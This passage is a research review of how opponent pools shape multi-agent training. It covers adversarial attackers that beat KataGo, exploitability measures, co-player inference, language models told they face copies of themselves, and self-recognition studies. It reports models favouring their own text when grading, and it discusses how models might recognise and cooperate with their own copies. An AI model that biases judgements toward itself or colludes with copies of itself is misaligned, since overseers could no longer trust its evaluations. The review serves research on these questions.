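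After nine rounds of training, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, provided it searched enough. But the ninth-round attacker still beat it by varying the ring, especially the small group inside. Humans find the variations almost equally easy to defend against, so the program had evidently not learned the general rule.

These results are strong evidence that training on known attacks can leave an agent open to close variants of them. The defence still made the program harder to attack, since the separately trained attacker did badly once the program searched more.

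An attacker's failure doesn't prove that a defence works. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so the defenders they faced looked robust, but the ninth-round attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

The retraining also weakened the program in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the version with nine rounds of defence in 66% of games. Producing the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

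Later work doesn't seem to have settled the question for Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations an agent handles badly and takes less compute because it doesn't train an attacker. This could help with the main bottleneck in Tseng and colleagues' procedure. They also suggested response oracles, or a defender that keeps updating while attackers learn, but tested neither.

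### Strangers and dedicated attackers

An agent can be robust to unfamiliar strategies if it plays well against opponents that it has never trained with and that haven't adapted to it. Robustness to a dedicated attacker is much harder, because the attacker can practise against the frozen agent until it finds a weakness. KataGo was strong against human professionals and other Go programs but did very badly against the ring attacker.

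Tseng and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by the least computation needed to train a dedicated attacker that wins a given share of games against it. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the computation used to train the agent, since an opponent trained the same way should win half the games. An attacker that could copy the agent's weights would reach 50% without any training.

An attack developed against one program can be a strategy that another program never met in training. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Training with a pool of opponents might protect an agent from attacks developed against other programs, even if it couldn't stop an attacker trained against that agent.

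In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested agents against separately trained opponents. They trained pools of five agents, some risk-seeking and others cautious, for a volleyball game and for ant sumo. The best agent from this pool beat a self-play agent in 64% of volleyball games and 67% of sumo bouts. An agent from a pool of five without these preferences won 56% and 53%, so the variety probably mattered more than the number of agents. But neither opponent had trained to exploit the other, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents would do against dedicated attackers.

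Measures that use a fixed set of opponents also miss any weakness that no member of the set exploits. AlphaStar's relative population performance compares the agents in two existing leagues. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, *Code-Space Response Oracles* reports exploitability within a fixed population of programs.

### Whether more opponents make an agent harder to attack

Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran the most direct test of pool size in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, comparing self-play agents with agents trained against pools of different sizes. The members of each pool differed only in their random starting weights and trained against the main agent, so they were closer to exploiters than to snapshots. After 25 million steps, Czempin and Gleave froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it.

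In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play agent, and almost twice as many to outperform an agent trained with 80 opponents. Larger pools generally gave more protection, though the results were noisy and the later additions helped less.

When the attackers continued to 50 million steps, they kept improving against the pool-trained agents but got worse against the self-play agents, so the self-play agents ended up looking more robust. Czempin and Gleave think the attackers' training against the self-play agents may simply have been less stable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a pool delays a successful attack than that it prevents one.

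Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only one player knows which is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Agents trained with two opponents were more robust than self-play agents, but increasing the number to 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has so few distinct strategies that two opponents are enough to cover them.

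If each of n opponents trains for as many steps as the main agent, the total computation is n + 1 times that of self-play. Training the laser tag agent with 80 opponents therefore took 81 times as much computation as self-play, but less than doubled the attackers' work.

### Whether more varied opponents help

Whether variety helps depends on how designers measure it. They often describe each policy by its scores against the opponents already in the pool, and favour policies with unusual scores. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a pool with a wider range of scores can be more exploitable than one with a narrower range.

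An example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "resign", that loses to the other three. Against an opponent that plays rock, paper scores 1, rock scores 0 and resign scores −1, so by this measure a pool of paper and resign is more varied than a pool of rock and paper. But scissors beats both moves in the more varied pool, so every mixture of them has an exploitability of 1. The best mixture of rock and paper has an exploitability of one third.

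Yao and colleagues instead favour policies that behave differently from every mixture of policies already in the pool. Adding any policy, chosen this way or not, can't increase the pool's population exploitability, so designers can't use this guarantee to predict how much an addition will help.

Zhang and colleagues included this method in their 2026 comparison of response oracles, which used the 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. They gave every method the same number of game steps and estimated population exploitability by training strong attackers. The table compares standard response oracles with versions that also reward variety.

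| Weights on pool members | Standard, 19.2 million steps | Varied, 19.2 million | Standard, 153.6 million | Varied, 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank, a ranking method | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Replicator dynamics, which favour above-average policies | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

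Exploitability fell in every case as training continued and the pools grew, so the effects of pool size and extra training can't be separated here. Rewarding variety made every version worse at first. By the end, it clearly helped with equal weights and replicator dynamics, but for the other two methods the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Choosing the right additions to the pool seems to matter more than variety alone. In four smaller tests, Zhang and colleagues changed their method to pick new members at random from the same candidates, instead of estimating which would reduce exploitability most. This was one of the two changes that hurt results most, even though the candidates were just as varied.

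A pool member also has little effect if the learner rarely plays against it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* suggests that equilibrium weights often concentrate on the newest counter-policy, which can produce a response that beats that policy but does poorly against the rest of the pool.

### Low exploitability without a pool

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) question whether pools are necessary. They compared training methods in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. The games are small enough for a computer to calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes, so the results don't depend on an attacker's skill.

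Rudolph and colleagues found that, over 7,000 training runs, neither neural fictitious self-play nor response oracles did better than ordinary self-play methods that limit the size of each update and reward some randomness in choosing moves. They suspect that earlier comparisons used poor settings for self-play, including too little reward for randomness.

This is good evidence that designers should tune plain self-play before adding an opponent pool, at least in games of this size. It doesn't show that the same methods would have found KataGo's weakness, since Go is far larger and has no hidden information.

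None of these comparisons tested whether agents could recognise their copies. But the self-play agents in Rudolph and colleagues' study trained only against themselves and were no more exploitable than those trained with pools, so an agent can become hard to exploit without being kept from meeting its copy.

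## 2025 to 2026: sequence models and language models that work out whom they face

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in Go or poker, two players can both gain by knowing whom they face. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play this game against a varied pool of co-players, without labels identifying them. The agents learned to work out what kind of co-player they faced and came to cooperate with each other. When the experimenters supplied labels or removed the varied pool, the agents ended up defecting.

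### A pool that taught agents to infer their co-player

In each of 100 rounds, a player either cooperates, which means it loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, or defects, which changes neither score. Two cooperators therefore gain 1 point each, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one player defects, it gains 2 points and the other player loses 1.

The learners are small neural networks that receive the full history of the current game. They play half their games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy is a set of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

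Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One is a standard method that treats the other player as part of the environment. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole record of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds. It then chooses action a after history h with a probability proportional to

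p(a | h) · exp(β · Q(h, a))

where p is the network's prediction of the agent's own move, Q is the average score in the simulations, and β sets how far those scores can pull the agent away from its predicted behaviour.

Both algorithms led to the same outcomes.

| Co-players in training | Labels | What the learners did with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random fixed strategies | No | Cooperated |
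| Learners and random fixed strategies | Yes | Defected |
| Learners only | No | Defected |

Each fixed strategy was labelled with its five probabilities, and each learner with a row of zeros. An agent that saw these labels could therefore tell from the first move that it was facing another learner, and it still defected. Knowing that the co-player learned in the same way was not enough to produce cooperation.

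The last row is slightly less clear for predictive policy improvement. Its network is normally pretrained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but in the run without the pool it was pretrained on random moves, so both the pool and the pretraining data changed. The standard algorithm isn't pretrained and also ended up defecting, which suggests that the pool itself mattered.

### How inference led to cooperation

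Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps and tested each one.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise how its co-player behaved and to settle on the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, which means rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains.
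3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and the two moved toward mutual cooperation.

Adapting makes a player vulnerable to extortion. Suppose an extortionist cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back 10/7 points on average in the next round. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 0.43 points a round, while the extortionist earns about 1.29. Against a player that always defects, the extortionist earns nothing, so extortion depends on the other player looking for its best response.

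Two players that both followed this rule and never changed would drift into mutual defection, because each defection would trigger another. The agents in step 3 could escape this because they still adapted during each game. When one agent's pressure made the other cooperate more, training strengthened the change.

The evidence for step 3 is weaker for the standard algorithm. Its agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

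In the full experiment, all three steps happened together. Early in training, the learners opened their games by trying to extort each other, and cooperation rose as the game went on. Once they identified a fixed strategy that didn't reward cooperation as tit-for-tat does, they mostly defected. They evidently treated the two kinds of co-player differently without being told which was which.

On this account, labels led to defection because they made the first step, inference, unnecessary. An agent that receives its co-player's exact strategy can respond to it without adapting during the game, and others can't extort an agent that doesn't adapt.

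This is evidence against the idea that a varied pool prevents agents from inferring whom they face. The best response differs widely across random strategies, so agents benefit greatly from knowing their co-player. Since they weren't told which one they faced, they had a reason to learn to work it out.

An agent could also easily tell another learner from the strategies in the pool. Suppose the other learner always cooperates after mutual cooperation. A randomly drawn strategy does so k times in a row with an average probability of 1/(k + 1), so 19 such rounds raise the odds that the opponent is a learner from even to 20 to 1. An agent that varies its own moves can identify the learner faster. If the learner always responds the same way to each of the four outcomes, seeing four responses to each raises the odds to 5⁴, or 625 to 1, in 16 rounds.

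However, each learner has its own weights and learns from its own games, so the other learner is not a copy. The agents therefore inferred the type of co-player, and they may have done so without comparing the co-player to themselves. Random strategies are also much easier to tell from a trained network than the network's own recent snapshots would be.

Weis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work in language models, which already adapt to what they read and were trained on many kinds of behaviour. Their agents were tiny by comparison, with 128 numbers of working memory, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction.

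### Telling a language model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how language models behave in a 20-round public goods game when a prompt names the opponent. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally.

A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it loses 0.2 against an independent opponent. If the opponent is a copy that always makes the same choice, the copy also contributes a point each time, and the player gains 0.6. An agent that reasons as Meulemans and colleagues describe would therefore contribute everything if it thought the chance of facing an exact copy was above one quarter.

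In the first study, Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other, it gave the model's own name, so GPT-4o's prompt named GPT-4o as its opponent. This was false, because the opponent was always the other model in the pair. Each prompt also included an instruction to prioritise the common good, an instruction to maximise the model's own points, or neither. Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each combination.

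Their second study used the same pairs with different prompts. The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when the prompt gave the model's own name, for games where both players had the same instruction.

| Model | Common good, first study | Own points, first study | Common good, second study | Own points, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
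| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

With neutral instructions on both sides, the name changed contributions by about half a point or less in both studies.

The reasoning about copies predicts the increases under selfish instructions in the first study, but not the decreases under cooperative instructions, because a model that cares about the common good has even more reason to contribute when it faces its copy. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of defection. The models rarely discussed playing themselves in their written reasoning, although they sometimes mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

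For every model except Llama 4, contributions already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the model had seen any moves, so the name alone must have caused the gap.

In the first study, the prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repetition, and in one game it counted the reminders up to the seventh. For the second study, Long and Teplica therefore reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning before each move.

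The paper describes the effects in the second study as slightly less pronounced, which understates the change. Across all four models and nine combinations of instructions, the average size of the effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and several effects reversed direction. The results show that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the opponent's name, but because the second study introduced all three revisions at once, we can't tell which one caused the change.

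In the third study, the models actually played themselves, with four instances of one model in each game, all given the same instruction, for 50 games per condition. With cooperative instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when the prompt named the other players, the opposite of its response in the two-player studies. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more with cooperative instructions but started defecting earlier with selfish ones. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more with selfish instructions, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Of the 12 comparisons, 7 were statistically significant.

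The first two studies could not test whether a model recognises its copy, because no copies were present. The third study comes closer, because the other players were copies in both conditions. A model that had worked this out from their play would have learned nothing new from the name, yet the name still changed behaviour. This suggests that at least some models had not worked it out. They had little evidence, since after each round they saw only the total contribution and their own scores.

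These experiments measure the effect of a label, the first of the possible self-identity cues. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

### Recognising their own writing

Language models usually produce text, which carries much more information about its author than a number from 0 to 10 does. Long and Teplica review several attempts to test whether models can recognise their own text without being told.

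In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models without special training. After further training, models that became better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly when grading, even where human readers would have rated the texts about equally.

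In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability among language models to recognise their own answers. They gave each model a set of answers to "security questions", including its own, and asked it to pick the one it had written. The models seemed to choose the answer they rated best, regardless of its source.

The second result suggests another way to read the first. If a model tends to prefer its own answers, a rule of "pick the best one" will often lead it to choose its own text, and it will appear to recognise its writing. The link between recognition and preference that Panickssery and colleagues found is equally compatible with this explanation and with the reverse, in which a model favours its own text because it recognises it. Separating the two requires samples in which the model's own text is clearly worse.

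*Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) reports a broader test of whether models understood that they were AI systems, how people had developed them, and that people had chosen their name and identity. Only 4 of 48 models passed, and larger models tended to do better. The test measures what a model knows about itself, so a model could pass and still fail to recognise its own text.

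*Tell me about yourself* (2025) is closer to what a player would need to recognise itself. Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic decisions, without describing the behaviour in words. The models could then describe it accurately.

This kind of self-knowledge could help a model recognise a copy of itself, and Betley and colleagues' method could be adapted to test whether it does. An experimenter would train a model to take more risks, then ask it to predict how an opponent it takes to be its copy will play. If the model predicted more risk-taking before seeing any moves, it would be applying knowledge about itself to the copy.

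The disagreement between the 2024 studies also matters for opponent pools, because a game gives a model more evidence than a single answer does. If each word counts as a move, the earlier table of identification times applies to text. With a difference of 0.1 nats per word, an observer could pick out one copy among 900 opponents in about 114 words. The 0.1 figure is only illustrative, and a model may not be able to use its own word probabilities this way, even though it computes them whenever it reads a text.

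### What the choice of opponent does to language-model training

Most researchers who train language models through games want the models to reason better. Like the builders of game-playing agents, they have found that the choice of opponent affects how well a skill carries over.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B by self-play and compared it with versions trained against a fixed expert opponent. The table gives results for models trained only on noughts and crosses. Scores are normalised returns. Where a game has two scores, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

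| Game | Self-play | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

The model trained against a fixed opponent was better at the training game, but the self-play model was better at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent causes overfitting, and most of the results in the table support them. The poker results are less clear because the model trained against the fixed opponent did much better when moving second. Averaged over both seats, it was ahead in Kuhn poker and only slightly behind in Leduc.

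The version trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this a collapse of strategy. An invalid move ends the game, so the model could also have scored zero because it no longer wrote its moves in the required format. In that case the scores would be weaker evidence about its strategy.

A fixed opponent doesn't always have this effect. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on noughts and crosses against a single opponent, the language model Qwen3-14B. Training raised its success rate against a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 40% to 78%, so what it had learned did not depend on the opponent it trained with.

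It also improved at games it had not practised. Its score on simple matrix games rose from 40% to 57%. Its success rate in a social deduction game rose from 25% to 33%, but with 100 test games this gain could be due to chance. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 53.4% to 56.3%, while its score on a mathematics test fell from 54.6% to 49.8%.

The two studies' results may differ because of the opponents they used. A language model makes mistakes and varies its play, so a single one may present a learner with more situations than an expert would. Lyu and colleagues did not include a self-play version, so their results can't show whether self-play would have worked even better.

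Self-play has its own form of overfitting. TactiCrafter, the Minecraft agent in *PillagerBench*, got worse at one scenario, Dash & Dine, after playing itself. The agent learned without any change to its language model's weights, by writing notes between games. These included a summary of the opposing team's tactics, which it inferred from that team's chat messages.

In a separate test of how closely those notes fitted one opponent, TactiCrafter played five games against the same built-in team, then a sixth against either that team or a different one.

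| Scenario | Points difference, same opponent | Points difference, different opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | 0.33 | −3.65 |
| Dash & Dine | 2.73 | −2.04 |

Even against a different opponent, TactiCrafter did better than it had in its first game, so some of its notes were generally useful. When TactiCrafter plays itself, its notes on the opponent describe its own tactics. An experimenter could read them to see whether the agent ever remarks on this, which isn't possible with the weights of AlphaStar or KataGo.

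*MARSHAL* includes an example of the same thing in a model's written reasoning. After receiving a hint in Hanabi, the model wrote, "Maybe they want me to play this card to the stack?" The same model controls both players during training, yet it wrote about its partner as someone else with their own intentions. One example can't show how the model usually represents its partner, but a model trained through self-play can evidently reason about its partner without mentioning that the partner is a copy.

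### Pools of different language models

A pool can also consist of different language models that train together. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models answered the same instruction, the rest of the pool scored the answers, and the models then trained on the results. No model competed with an exact copy of itself, though one pool of nine included five versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

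Hahn and colleagues tested pools of different sizes on mathematics problems. The best model from a pool of four scored 87.5%, from a pool of six 88.0% and from a pool of eight 86.5%, compared with 85.7% for the single-model baseline. They suggest that a very large pool dilutes the competition each model faces. The margins of error were about ±2 percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance. Doubling the pool from four models to eight brought no visible benefit.

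They also compared ways of choosing opponents. Each model had a reputation score based on its past results, and the default schedule started with unequal pairs and moved toward equal ones.

| Choice of opponent | Score |
|---|---|
| From unequal to equal pairs (default) | 86.5% |
| From equal to unequal pairs | 87.8% |
| Closest in reputation | 87.5% |
| Furthest in reputation | 86.1% |

The default ran for eight rounds of training and the alternatives for only two, so the comparison doesn't establish which schedule is best. All four did better than the baseline, so designers have some freedom, at least on this test, to choose opponents for reasons other than performance.

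Recognising familiar text could distort this kind of training even though the learner never faces a copy of itself. The other models act as judges, and in the pool with five Qwen versions, a Qwen judge will often score answers from other Qwen versions. If it favours text that resembles its own, as Panickssery and colleagues' findings suggest it might, those versions would win more often than their answers merit, and the whole pool would train on the biased results. Weighting the judges by reputation would not remove a bias that several of them share.

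### What a language model brings to the pool

A game-playing network such as AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns about other players only from its games. A label such as "opponent 7" means nothing to it until training connects the label to a way of playing. But a language model is trained on text about other language models, their makers and often their habits. This would explain how a name in a prompt could change contributions in the public goods game from the first move.

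Prior knowledge of this kind may make a mixed pool less effective at hiding a copy. If a designer adds several well-known models to the pool, the learner may already recognise their styles. If it can rule those models out, its opponent is more likely to be its copy. This is an inference, since neither Hahn and colleagues nor Long and Teplica tested whether models identify each other by style.

One of Hahn and colleagues' measurements does make it more plausible. They tracked each model's answer length and vocabulary variety over eight rounds of training. The models differed from each other more than any one of them changed, so competing and learning from the same judgements did not make their styles converge. An observer could still use these differences to tell some models apart late in training.

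Like other pools of ancestors, a pool of earlier versions of the same model might keep the learner from recognising its exact current self, but it would not keep the learner from recognising an opponent as some version of that model. For a language model, this broader recognition may matter more, because two versions usually share a name and most of their training, and a model that cooperates with "itself" may cooperate with any version.

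Different instructions can disguise a copy, as AlphaStar's assigned strategies may have done. In the public goods game, a model told to be selfish plays very differently from the same model told to cooperate, and an observer could not tell from their contributions alone that they are the same model. A copy is harder to disguise in conversation. A designer could have another model paraphrase every message before the learner reads it, which would hide vocabulary and length but leave the arguments and choices intact. Limiting players to numbers would remove most of the stylistic evidence, but the model would never practise negotiating, explaining or persuading.
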